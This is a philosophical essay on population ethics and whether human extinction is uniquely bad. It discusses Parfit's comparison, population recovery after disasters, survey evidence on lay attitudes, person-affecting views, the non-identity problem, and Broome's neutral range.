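Wild animals complicate the sum further. Populations of land vertebrate species have fallen by 28% on average over about forty years, and those of marine vertebrates by 22%. If wild animals' lives are mostly worth living, humans are displacing a very large number of modestly good lives to make room for a smaller number of better ones. This is the choice between A and Z again, and a defender of the total view who accepts the repugnant conclusion may have to favour the animals. If most wild animals' lives are bad, their decline counts in humanity's favour. Over very long periods, animals may also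 need us, since Ord suggests that only our descendants' technology could protect life on Earth as the Sun brightens.

Mogensen notes that the two-number version of the total view also changes this calculation. If the best human lives contain higher goods, and a chicken's life is only slightly bad in the lower respect, then no number of such chicken lives outweighs those human lives. This conclusion suits anyone who wants humanity to survive, which may be a reason to distrust it, since we invented the distinction between higher and lower pleasures and placed our own on the higher side.

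The online essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* makes a more hopeful argument, based on what future agents will want. It concedes that if we simply project the current welfare of humans and animals, it is unclear whether we should support spreading sentient beings to other planets. But it argues that future agents will probably value either the things we value or things to which we are indifferent, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we disvalue. If they are powerful enough to shape the world as they like, they should push it towards good far more often than towards evil.

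The argument gives some reason for optimism about what our descendants will deliberately create, but much less about what they will tolerate, because suffering can also come from indifference. Factory farmers make chickens suffer as a by-product of producing cheap meat, not because they want the suffering. Powerful agents who cared about something neutral could likewise cause misery on a huge scale without anybody valuing it. Mogensen mentions the worry that we may treat future digital minds mainly as tools, and such minds would take few resources to copy.

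### If smaller disasters cast long shadows

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the population would recover after the 99% war. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, grant for the sake of argument that more good lives are always better and that most of them lie in the far future. But they doubt that only extinction would greatly reduce the number of people who will ever live.

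If the population stayed 80% smaller forever after the war that kills eight of the ten, only 18 later people would live instead of 90, and the total would be 480 + 18 × 60 = 1,560. The first eight deaths would then reduce the long-run total by 4,640 units, and the last two by 1,160. The larger difference is now between peace and the smaller war, even though the ethical assumptions are the same. With Parfit's own figures, if the 99% loss were permanent, the difference between peace and the 99% war would be 99 times the difference between that war and extinction.

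Would populations recover? Alexandrie and Eden examine three standard models of how many children people have.

- **Social norms.** Culture fixes the size of families, whatever people earn. A population that loses half its members may grow again, but it stays half as large as it would have been.
- **Malthus.** Natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land, incomes rise, people have more children, and numbers climb back to the old ceiling.
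- **Barro and Becker.** Parents weigh children against consumption. When workers are scarce wages rise, so families can afford more children, but every hour spent on them costs more in lost pay. If the second effect is stronger, the survivors have fewer children and the initial loss grows.

The population clearly recovers only in the Malthusian model, where resources limit its size. But in that model, permanently expanding resources also permanently raises the population, so saving lives may not be the best way to increase the number of future people. Protecting farmland from permanent destruction could do as much for the future as preventing a proportional number of deaths. Economists generally consider the model a poor guide to modern families, since fertility has fallen as incomes have risen.

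Alexandrie and Eden's calculations with the Barro–Becker model suggest that disasters killing more than about 13% of people would reduce the population by an even larger proportion in the long run. They warn against reading much into those figures. Their stronger argument concerns disasters that destroy both people and capital. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, houses and machines, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. If doubling workers and capital doubles output, as economists usually assume, wages and the reasons for having children also stay the same, so the population remains half as large as it would have been.

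They compare disasters by a ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of current lives lost

Extinction scores 1, because both losses are total. A war that permanently halves the population also scores 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.5), while a disaster from which humanity fully recovers scores close to 0. Suppose governments already spend enough on each danger that another dollar would save the same number of current lives whichever danger it went to. A donor who cares about the long run should then look for the danger with the highest ratio, and has no special reason to choose extinction.

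This is a serious objection to the claim that extinction is unique, though not to the claim that it is terrible. But economists built these models to explain family size over decades or generations, and the objection works only if they hold for as long as humanity lasts. Over a million years, norms about families will presumably change many times, and a population that keeps growing must eventually reach some limit of land or energy. Once it does, the Malthusian model becomes relevant again, and a war in the distant past may make little difference to how many people there are. On the other hand, fertility is now below replacement in most rich and middle-income countries, so we can't assume that a devastated population would grow back.

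### Who agrees with Parfit?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. A large majority of the general public ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted people as finding extinction *uniquely bad* if they chose the difference between the second and third.

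Participants in the control group saw only the outcomes. One group read about zebras instead of humans, and another read about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth group read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, which explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. The last group read that, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

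| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American sample 855, and the student sample 196. Only 71 participants had made existential risk their main cause, so their percentages are rough. Among the public, every increase over the control group was statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States.

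So Parfit was right about most people, at least when they are told only the outcomes. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long run. They also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggest that careful thought may lead towards Parfit's answer. Alexandrie and Eden's work suggests another explanation for part of the result. Participants given the control version aren't told whether humanity recovers. Anyone who doubts that it will recover has good reason to find the loss of the first 80% worse than the loss of the rest, even if she cares about future people as much as Parfit did.

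The jump in the utopia group also doesn't show that people accept the Argument from Additional Lives. The text they read contrasts a wonderful future with the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", so it appeals to the ideal goods as much as to the number of happy people. A separate survey asked 183 Americans directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. Those who said yes were only slightly more likely to think extinction bad, while those who expected a better future objected to extinction much more strongly.

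More recent surveys measure how bad people think extinction would be and how much priority they think it deserves, without using Parfit's comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, while between 7% and 9% thought it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. On average, participants considered extinction bad even if it involved no suffering, whereas the equivalence view holds that such an extinction would be bad only if it caused early deaths.

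Yet Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight public issues, below healthcare, poverty and education. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. For Chinese participants the figures were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities. In one experiment, people first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. They then typically required a 9.5% chance of extinction, rather than 20%, before making its prevention the top priority, but the exercise didn't change how they would divide resources between extinction and issues such as education. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, then were told to apply this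 method to extinction. Their priorities stayed the same, and their estimates of the chance of extinction fell.

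## The view that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone

If the 90 later people never live, as in CHILDLESS, nobody is deprived of the welfare they would have had. Many philosophers conclude that its absence is no loss. They rely on what Parfit called the *Narrow Person-Affecting Principle*, which holds that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, suggests that this principle may best explain the common reaction to extinction, because people imagine extinction as a disaster full of suffering.

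The argument about CHILDLESS is short:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. The ten existing people have a welfare of 80 in both CHILDLESS and CONTINUE, so CHILDLESS is not worse for them.
3. The 90 later people don't exist in CHILDLESS, so it is not worse for them either.
4. So CHILDLESS is not worse than CONTINUE.

The principle gives only a necessary condition for an outcome to be worse, so it can't show by itself that any outcome is worse. Its defenders normally add that an outcome is worse if it is worse for some people and better for nobody. In KILLING, each of the ten loses 40 units and no one benefits, so it is worse than both CHILDLESS and CONTINUE. The ten lose just as much in REPLACEMENT, which is no better than KILLING because the 90 new minds are not better off than they would otherwise have been.

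This is the equivalence view, derived from a general principle about value. Greaves (2016) calls it the "dismissive view" in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, because people who see nothing bad in the missing lives tend to think that very small risks of extinction aren't worth much worry.

### Narveson's argument

Critics of utilitarianism used to object that it obliges us to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replies that utilitarianism requires only that whoever exists be as happy as possible. On his reading, every duty exists for someone's sake, so we must be able to say whose happiness an act would change.

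Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the Fervians will soon be much happier. A city of blissful Martians is about to join the country. Average happiness will rise, but no current Fervian will be any happier. The king has merely changed whom he means by "Fervians". Narveson thinks we make the same mistake when we say that having a happy child increases happiness. Apart from side effects such as the parents' joy, the birth makes nobody already alive happier. It doesn't make the child happier either, because she was not less happy before she existed.

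The philosopher J. J. C. Smart said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones. Narveson calls this preference a matter of taste. He argues that we ought to keep our promises but needn't make as many as possible, and that we likewise needn't create people in order to have duties to them. He concludes that a universe containing people is not morally better than an empty one. In 1973 he summarized his position in the slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...".

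Misery is different, because a duty to relieve suffering can go unmet only if someone suffers. A couple break that duty if they have a child they know will be miserable, but they break no duty to make their child happy if they have no child. This is the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that there is reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one for its own sake. Narveson also allows that people might have a duty to have children if the existing population would otherwise suffer.

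The king of Fervia misleads his subjects, but he could truthfully say that the country will contain more happiness. The dispute is about whether this makes things better, and Narveson settles it by assuming that only changes in somebody's happiness matter. His comparison with promises is also doubtful. Joy and friendship seem good in themselves, but a world where nobody had ever promised anything would not be worse for lacking kept promises.

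### Whose welfare counts?

Person-affecting views, as philosophers call theories built on this thought, come in several varieties. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes them as making the importance of a person's welfare depend on when she exists, or on whether she is actual or merely possible. The main versions are:

- **Presentism**, which counts only people alive when we choose.
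- **Actualism**, which counts everyone who ever actually exists, including people not yet born.
- **Necessitarianism**, which counts only people who will exist whatever we choose.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a fourth version. She thinks that merely possible people matter as much as anyone else, but that some of their losses don't count. On her *loss distinction thesis*, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome.

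These views disagree about policies with delayed effects. Suppose a town of 1,000 people can bury toxic waste cheaply or safely. Cheap burial leaves each resident 1 unit better off, but the waste leaks in a century, when another 1,000 people live there. With safe burial, the people living there then would each have a welfare of 60. There are three possibilities:

- **Same people.** The choice doesn't affect who is born, and the leak lowers each person's welfare from 60 to 50.
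- **Different people, good lives.** The choice changes who is born. Cheap burial leads to people at 50, and safe burial to entirely different people at 60.
- **Different people, bad lives.** As before, but the people born after cheap burial have lives of −20.

The table shows which burial each view favours. It adds up gains and losses on the assumption that creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it but creating a good life benefits nobody.

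| View | Same people | Different people, good lives | Different people, bad lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| Necessitarianism | safe | cheap | cheap |
| Actualism | safe | cheap | whichever the town doesn't choose |
| Roberts | safe | cheap | safe |

Presentism, the view that only people alive now matter morally, gives the wrong answer even in a simple case. A leak of buried waste hurts a child just as much if she was born after the burial. Greaves objects that presentism also can't rank a blissful future above a hellish one when nobody now alive would see either.

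The actualist's answer about bad lives is stranger, because whatever the town does, it should have done the other thing. If the town buries the waste cheaply, 1,000 people actually suffer, so it should have chosen safe burial. If it chooses safe burial, those people never exist and their suffering doesn't count, so the residents have given up a benefit for nothing. Roberts avoids this because she counts the misery against cheap burial whether or not the town chooses it.

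Necessitarianism does better than presentism only when the same people will be born whatever we choose, which is rare over a century. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out that almost any action soon changes which children people conceive, so necessitarianism excludes nearly all future people. The paper describes the philosopher Michael Plant as using such a view to favour short-run help for existing long-lived creatures, including humans and dogs but not chickens or ants.

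### Glover's drug

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone alive infertile and perfectly content. Suppose the drug raises the welfare of each person in the ten-person example from 80 to 90, and no one is born after them. The ten gain 100 units of welfare in total, and nobody dies early or suffers.

Taking the drug is now *better* than CONTINUE on every view in the table, because the ten gain and the 90 people who never live lose nothing that counts. This would hold even if each of the ten gained only a single unit. On the total view, by contrast, the drug scores 900 and CONTINUE scores 6,200. So the person-affecting position implies not only that we should be indifferent between CHILDLESS and CONTINUE, but also that we should end humanity for a small improvement in the lives of the last generation. Da Silva adds that, on a strict version, even early deaths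 need not make extinction bad if the people who die gain enough beforehand.

Roberts warns that the case is hard to imagine, because most people's lives would go worse if there were no more babies, and it is odd to think that well-being could come from a pill. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, describes a version of his case about very long lives in which living for a thousand years makes us infertile. A longer life is at least a familiar reason to accept infertility, though people would still have to live without children.

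According to Roberts, McMahan thinks that if the drug benefits everyone alive and is still a disaster, the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives, and those people must matter for their own sakes. But Frick could explain the disaster by appealing to humanity's final value instead. The case challenges the Narrow Principle but doesn't establish what the further loss is.

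Narveson could accept the result, since he denies that a world with people is better than one without. The principle's implications when humanity survives are much harder to accept.

### The non-identity problem

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a community that must choose between conserving its resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better at first and much worse for later generations, although their lives are still worth living. In CONTINUE, the community conserves its resources, and the ten present people have a welfare level of 80, while 90 later people have 60. In DEPLETION, the ten have 85, while 90 later people have 30.

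The 90 later people under DEPLETION are not the same people as the 90 under CONTINUE. If your parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had a different child. A major economic policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these effects spread until, after a few generations, nobody alive under DEPLETION would have existed under CONTINUE. We would naturally say that DEPLETION harms these later people, but their lives are worth living, so it isn't worse for them than never existing. DEPLETION is better for the ten and worse for no one, so the Narrow Principle implies that it can't be worse than CONTINUE.

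This view faces the *non-identity problem*. If we accept it, we can apparently "do no wrong" in choices that change who will exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* puts it. In Parfit's climate example, a cheap energy policy leads centuries later to floods and droughts that kill many people. These people would never have been born under a cleaner policy, so choosing the cheap one is not worse even for them.

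He isolates the problem with three women:

- **Ruth** is pregnant. Without a painless treatment, her child will die at forty instead of eighty.
- **Sarah** can conceive only children who will die at forty, though their lives will probably be well worth living.
- **Clare** will have a child who dies at forty if she conceives now, but a different child who lives to eighty if she waits two months.

Ruth would clearly harm her child by refusing treatment. Most people think Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. Parfit therefore concludes that Clare's choice is wrong because she could easily have had a different child with a longer life, not because she harms her child or violates the child's rights.

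If Parfit is right about Clare and about depletion, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody, and the first premise of the argument about CHILDLESS is false. But it doesn't follow that CHILDLESS *is* worse. Parfit treats cases with different numbers of people as the hardest. He says that many people are unsure whether more happy lives would be better, but still believe that, whoever exists, it is better if they are happier.

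### Repairs that leave CHILDLESS no worse

One response is to accept the surprising verdict. The philosopher David Boonin argues that an act that is worse for no one is not wrong, even when it makes the outcome much worse. He compares Clare's choice to declining to give a small sum that would save a distant child, which most people think permissible. Parfit replies that we may sometimes refuse to bear a burden, but that it is wrong to make things go much worse when the alternative would burden no one. Risberg argues in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's reasoning would also permit creating someone with a life not worth living instead of someone with a good life.

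Boonin's position supports the equivalence view less than one might expect. He allows that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, so he could say that the ten in CHILDLESS do nothing wrong and still agree that something has been lost.

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, gives a harder case for anyone who thinks Clare may have either child. Suppose we can create Amy with a welfare of 1 or Bobby with a welfare of 100. On this view, we may do either. Now suppose we can also create both at 10. If creating only Amy is still permissible, we may leave her at 1 when she could have had 10 and Bobby could also have had a good life. If creating both is permissible, we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 just to add a mediocre life. And if we must now create only Bobby, then adding an option that we shouldn't choose has made it wrong to create only Amy,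 which was permissible before.

Thornley compares this last possibility to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter said there was also cherry.

A different repair compares people by the role they fill. Clare's choice isn't worse for any particular child, but it is in a sense worse for "her child", whoever that turns out to be. Caspar Hare uses this sense to explain why she should wait. In the same way, DEPLETION is worse for "the next generation", which has a welfare of 30 per person instead of 60. This fits how people usually talk about future generations. But in CHILDLESS there is no next generation, so there is nobody in that role to be badly off.

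Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, develops a more formal theory along these lines, which he says solves the non-identity problem and avoids the repugnant conclusion. Roughly, it pairs as many people as possible across two outcomes, one to one, and measures how far each falls short of his or her counterpart. Someone who exists in both outcomes is paired with himself. Applied to the ten-person example, this works as follows:

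- **DEPLETION and CONTINUE.** Each of the 90 later people under DEPLETION falls short of a counterpart by 30, which adds up to 2,700. In CONTINUE the ten fall short by 5 each, a total of 50. CONTINUE is much better.
- **CHILDLESS and CONTINUE.** The ten fare equally well in both. The 90 have no counterparts in CHILDLESS, so nobody there falls short of anyone. Neither outcome is worse.
- **REPLACEMENT and CONTINUE.** The ten lose 400. The 90 new minds do as well as the 90 later humans, so the end of humanity adds nothing to the loss.

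So matching people can solve the non-identity problem without treating extinction as a further loss. But such views can also make extinction look too attractive. Thornley discusses a choice between having no children and having twins, where we can give Amy 99 and Bobby 100 or the other way round. Either way, one twin could have been slightly better off. If that counts against having twins, and their good lives count for nothing, we should have no children. The same reasoning counts against CONTINUE whenever later people could have shared their resources differently, because only CHILDLESS then guarantees that nobody is worse off than they could have been.

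Thornley also presents a problem for every view on which we must create the better-off of two people but need not create anyone. Suppose pulling one lever creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling another prevents Bobby from being created at level 100. If the levers are tied together, pulling them is wrong, because it creates Amy instead of Bobby. Now suppose the levers are separate and we decide about Amy first. Creating her seems fine, since we can still create Bobby. Declining to create Bobby then also seems fine, since we need not create anyone. But together these two choices create Amy instead of Bobby, which is the same result as pulling the tied levers.

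To avoid this, one must accept one of three unattractive claims: that the rope makes a moral difference, that it was wrong to create Amy, or that having created Amy obliges us to create Bobby. Comparing roles doesn't help, because Amy already exists when we decide about Bobby. Thornley concludes that we should reject person-affecting views and that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction. The second conclusion also requires a replacement theory that gives substantial weight to future lives, and he says many do.

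### Repairs that make extinction a further loss

A *two-tier view* gives more weight to harm to particular people, but still gives some weight to outcomes that are worse for nobody. This explains why DEPLETION, a non-identity case, is bad, but not as bad as an ordinary injury. If we extend the view to missing lives and count each at a tenth of its welfare, the loss of the 90 comes to 540, more than the 400 that the ten lose in KILLING. At a twentieth, it comes to only 270. The choice of weight therefore determines which loss is greater in this small example, but it matters much less if the future could contain trillions of people.

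Roberts objects that defenders of two-tier views rarely say what the weight is. She imagines holding a kitten that needs rescuing, and asks whether we could leave it to suffer if we brought twenty happy kittens into existence instead. She thinks no number would be enough. She seems right about how we may treat the kitten, but her example doesn't show that the other kittens' lives have no value.

The most direct repair is to say that existence can benefit a person. Parfit takes this idea from McMahan, who calls a good life an *existential benefit* to whoever lives it. The idea relies on Kaczmarek and Beard's distinction between what is good for someone and what is better for her, though *Possible People* points out that existential benefits can sometimes be compared. If we could cause the same person to live for either 60 or 80 years, either life would benefit him, and the longer one would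 be better for him.

A critic will say that nothing can benefit us unless the alternative would have been worse for us. Parfit answers that many good things, such as friendship, are good in themselves and not only by comparison. He gives the case of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Sam's life would be bad for him, even though never existing would not be better for him, since he would not be there to benefit. If a life can harm someone in this way, Parfit sees no good reason to deny that a happy life can benefit someone too.

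Parfit then replaces the Narrow Principle with a *Wide Principle*, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited people, whether or not they are the same people. DEPLETION is worse because it benefits its 90 people less than CONTINUE benefits a different 90. CHILDLESS is worse because it provides none of the benefits that the 90 would have received. Parfit thinks the outcome with thousand-year lives is also worse, because those lives would probably be much less good for us than humanity's survival would be for the many people who came after us.

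The Wide Principle seems to lead back to the repugnant conclusion, since enough slight benefits could add up to more than a smaller number of great ones. Parfit rejected the principle for this reason but returned to it three decades later, as *On Parfit's Wide Dual Principle* (2019) describes. In his revised version, an outcome is also better in one way if it benefits *each* person more. If we measure that by the average, it favours CHILDLESS (80) over CONTINUE (62). The total benefit still favours CONTINUE, so the theory needs a way to weigh the two.

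Roberts accepts that existence can benefit people but argues that extinction does not have to be a further loss. She argues that McMahan's explanation is missing a step. Even if the 90 matter for their own sakes and would benefit by living, we still need a reason to count their missing out against an outcome in which they never exist. Under her loss distinction thesis, it does not count against that outcome.

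Parfit's argument about Sam doesn't settle this, because Roberts can say that Sam's misery counts against the outcome in which he exists. But her thesis still faces the original problem about DEPLETION. If the only alternative is CONTINUE, the 90 people at 30 have lost nothing, since in CONTINUE they would not exist. She could object to DEPLETION if some third policy would have made those same people better off. If there is no such policy, she has to say that DEPLETION is no worse than CONTINUE.

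## Whether adding a happy life is neutral

Someone can reject the Narrow Principle, agree with Parfit that Clare should wait for the child who will live longer, and still doubt that more happy people make the world better. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse, apart from any effects on others.

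Broome sees the intuition in how we judge ordinary policies. When safer roads save people's lives, many of them later have children, and their descendants eventually far outnumber them. If we counted the descendants' welfare, it would far exceed the benefit to the people saved, but economists who put a value on road safety routinely ignore it. A shortage of resources doesn't explain this. If newcomers took more from the rest of us than they gained themselves, the same would be true on average of people already alive, and we would be glad when they died, which we are not.

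The intuition has limits. Nearly everyone thinks that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, and some people think that adding an extremely good life makes it better. Frick notes in *On the survival of humanity* that van Gogh or Kafka may have made the world better through their art, however their lives went for them. Broome calls the welfare levels between these limits, at which adding a person is neutral, the *neutral range*. If the later people in CONTINUE, each at welfare level 60, fall within this range, then adding a happy life does not always make the world better. In that case, the first premise of the Argument from Additional Lives is false, and the argument gives us no reason to prefer CONTINUE to CHILDLESS.

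The procreation asymmetry combines the intuition that adding a happy life is neutral with the claim that there is reason not to create miserable lives. Some philosophers state it as a claim about what we ought to do, and others as a claim about which outcomes are better. The first claim could be true and the second false, because a couple might do nothing wrong by remaining childless even if the world would have been better with their child in it.

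### Why neutral can't mean equally good

Broome shows that if there is a neutral range, meaning a range of welfare levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, then adding someone in that range can't always leave the world exactly as good as it was. Suppose we add a fifth person to a world of four, and her welfare is either 60 or 30, both within the range. If neutral meant equally good, each world of five would be exactly as good as the world of four, so the two worlds of five would be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the world with the fifth person at 60 is plainly better, because she is much better off in it and nobody is worse off.

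So if neutral means equally good, at most one level of welfare can be neutral. Broome eventually accepts this. On his view, adding a life above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. Since he is unsure where the level is, he doesn't know whether the absence of future people would be good or bad, although he finds bad more plausible.

Anyone who wants to keep the neutral range has to say that the world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the world without her, nor equally good. Broome calls such outcomes *incommensurate*, and Parfit's imprecise equality between Einstein and Bach is one such relation. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France. The proof then fails, because two outcomes can both be incommensurate with a third even though one is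 better than the other.

### Welfare as a conditional value

Broome objects that incommensurateness looks like an evasion here. Sartre's student faced a conflict between two very different values, love of his mother and loyalty to his country. But adding a happy person seems only to produce more of a value the world already contains, so it is unclear why a world with more of that value should be hard to compare with a world with less.

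Frick answers that welfare is valuable on condition that someone exists to have it. Like Narveson, he compares providing welfare to keeping a promise, which matters only once we have made one. If people exist, it matters that their lives go well, but this gives us no reason to create more people with good lives. The comparison also explains the asymmetry, because creating someone who will be miserable is like making a promise we know we'll break, which it is better not to do.

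The analogy is imperfect because a promise is either kept or broken, whereas a good life can always be better. This helps explain why a happy life can't be exactly as good as no life, even though a kept promise may be exactly as good as no promise. We can use the value of welfare to rank lives once there are people to live them, but not to decide whether there should be more people.

Frick adds that this value depends on *somebody's* existing, but not on any particular person's. Suppose one person will have a welfare of 5 whatever we do, and we can create either a second person at 3 or a different person at 5. Frick says creating the person at 5 is better, although it is not better for anyone. CONTINUE and DEPLETION both contain 90 later people, and the 90 in CONTINUE fare better, so he can also say that CONTINUE is better. Roberts could not say this when those were the only two options.

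*Against Conditional Beneficence*, an online critique of the paper in which Frick develops this account, objects that he conflates reasons directed at an individual with reasons that depend on the individual's existence. A reason can be of the first kind without being of the second. If Parfit and McMahan are right that a good life benefits the person who lives it, we might create someone for her own sake although she would not otherwise exist. Frick needs a further argument that we can have reason to benefit people only if they will exist anyway. The comparison with promises doesn't provide one, because we don't act for the sake of a promise.

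Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, answers the charge of fudging differently. On his account, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are *on a par* if we may prefer either one. It seems reasonable for one person to prefer a world with an extra happy inhabitant and for another to prefer the world without her. If neither is mistaken, the two worlds are on a par, even though there is no clash of values. This describes what incommensurateness is more than it explains it, but it makes the relation seem less mysterious.

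### The greediness objection

Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is *greedy*. If a change harms existing people but also adds a person, the neutrality of the addition can prevent the harm from making the outcome worse. The table gives an example, assuming that adding a person at any level from 1 to 4 is neutral.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
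|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | never exists |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Leave D aside for now. The objection runs:

1. B is A with a fourth person added in the neutral range, so B is not worse than A.
2. B and C contain the same four people. In C the third person loses 1 and the fourth gains 3, and the worst-off person is better off than in B. So C is better than B.
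3. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it isn't. So C is not worse than A.
4. But C differs from A in only two ways. The third person is worse off, which is bad, and there is a fourth person, which is neutral. Something bad together with something neutral should be bad, so C should be worse than A.

Broome concludes that there is no neutral range. If adding people can cancel a harm, it isn't neutral in the sense that made neutrality attractive.

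Frick replies using D. Someone who rejects greediness has to say that C is worse than A, because the third person loses 1 and the added person makes no difference. By the same reasoning, D is better than A, because the third person again loses 1 but the second gains 2. Yet C and D contain the same four people and the same four welfare levels, 2, 3, 4 and 4. They differ only in that the second and fourth people have swapped levels. An impartial judge, who doesn't care who has which level, must say that C and D are equally good. They can't be if one is better than A and the other is worse. So anyone who is impartial and believes in a neutral range has to accept that neutrality is greedy.

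Broome can accept every step of this argument and still reject the neutral range. If the range, impartiality and the absence of greediness can't all be combined, we could give up the range. The problem doesn't arise on his own theory, because the fourth person has a welfare of 4 in C and 2 in D, and at most one of those levels can be neutral. Frick's reply shows that we should expect greediness from an impartial theory with a neutral range, but it doesn't show that we should want such a theory.

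Whether greediness is a defect depends on what "neutral" means. Rabinowicz separates two meanings. A change is neutral in the weaker sense if, made by itself, it leaves the world neither better nor worse, and in the stronger sense if we can ignore it when judging a larger change that includes it. Greediness is a problem only for the stronger sense. Broome originally defined neutrality in the weaker sense, but in a 2012 book he built the stronger one into his statement of the intuition. Frick regards this as a significant departure.

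The stronger sense is the one that would be useful in practice. Broome's example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people and change how many people are ever born. We would like to say that the killing makes it bad and that we can ignore the change in population. But if neutrality is greedy, a large enough increase or decrease in population could cancel out the badness of all those deaths. Global warming might then not be bad, which Broome thinks is absurd.

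Rabinowicz replies that Broome's own theory is in much the same position, because Broome thinks it is vague where the single neutral level lies. Imagine two people at 30 and 40, and compare them with a world in which both fall to 3 and there are 100 more people at 3. Each person contributes the difference between his or her welfare and the neutral level:

| Neutral level | Two people, at 30 and 40 | 102 people, all at 3 |
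|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 + 39 = 68 | 102 × 2 = 204 |
| 3 | 27 + 37 = 64 | 102 × 0 = 0 |

The larger population is better if the neutral level is 1, despite the original pair's enormous losses, and worse if the neutral level is 3. If it is vague which level is neutral, it is indeterminate which world is better. Someone who finds it incredible that global warming might not be bad seems to have little reason to be happier with the claim that there is no fact about whether it is bad. Broome can at least say that he never claimed that adding people was neutral.

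### What greediness implies for the four outcomes

The problem with accepting greediness is clearest in REPLACEMENT. KILLING is worse than CHILDLESS, and REPLACEMENT involves the same early deaths, followed by 90 new minds at 60. In an imagined variant, the ten live full lives at 80 and the 90 new minds have 50 each. If 50 is in the neutral range, this variant is not worse than CHILDLESS. REPLACEMENT contains the same 100 beings as the variant, but the ten have 400 units less between them and the new minds have 900 more. If that makes REPLACEMENT better than the variant, then REPLACEMENT can't be worse than CHILDLESS, and adding 90 new minds has made up for ten violent deaths.

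Someone could block this by denying that 90 gains of 10 outweigh ten losses of 40. Rabinowicz concedes a similar point about his example with 102 people, where each newcomer gains far less than each of the original pair loses. But it would be odd to reject every trade of this sort, and a single acceptable trade makes neutrality greedy. A defender of neutrality can still condemn the killers, because the ten have a complaint that the newcomers' happiness doesn't remove, but he gives up the claim that the killing made the whole outcome worse than CHILDLESS.

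Greediness also has the advantage of blocking the Narrow Principle's conclusion that Glover's drug, which leaves the ten infertile but at 90 each, is better than CONTINUE. Suppose instead that the ten have 90 each and 90 later people have 50 each. If 50 is in the neutral range, this outcome is not worse than taking the drug. CONTINUE has the same number of people as this outcome, but the ten have 100 units less in total and the later people have 900 more, so it seems better. If so, CONTINUE is not worse than taking the drug either. The absence of the later people prevents the small gain to the ten from making the drug better overall. A believer in neutrality can therefore deny that we should end humanity for a slight improvement in our own lives, although she can't say that CONTINUE is *better* than the drug.

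### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

So far the later people in CONTINUE have all had good lives. A real future would also contain some miserable people, and the asymmetry then seems to have a much worse implication than indifference. Mogensen's *Do not go gentle* discusses an argument from the philosopher Nils Holtug. He imagines that we can either continue the human race or let it end by having no children, and that we would be equally happy either way. Among billions of future people, a few would surely be miserable. On the asymmetry, their misery counts against creating them and the happiness of the others counts for nothing, so it would be better to let humanity end.

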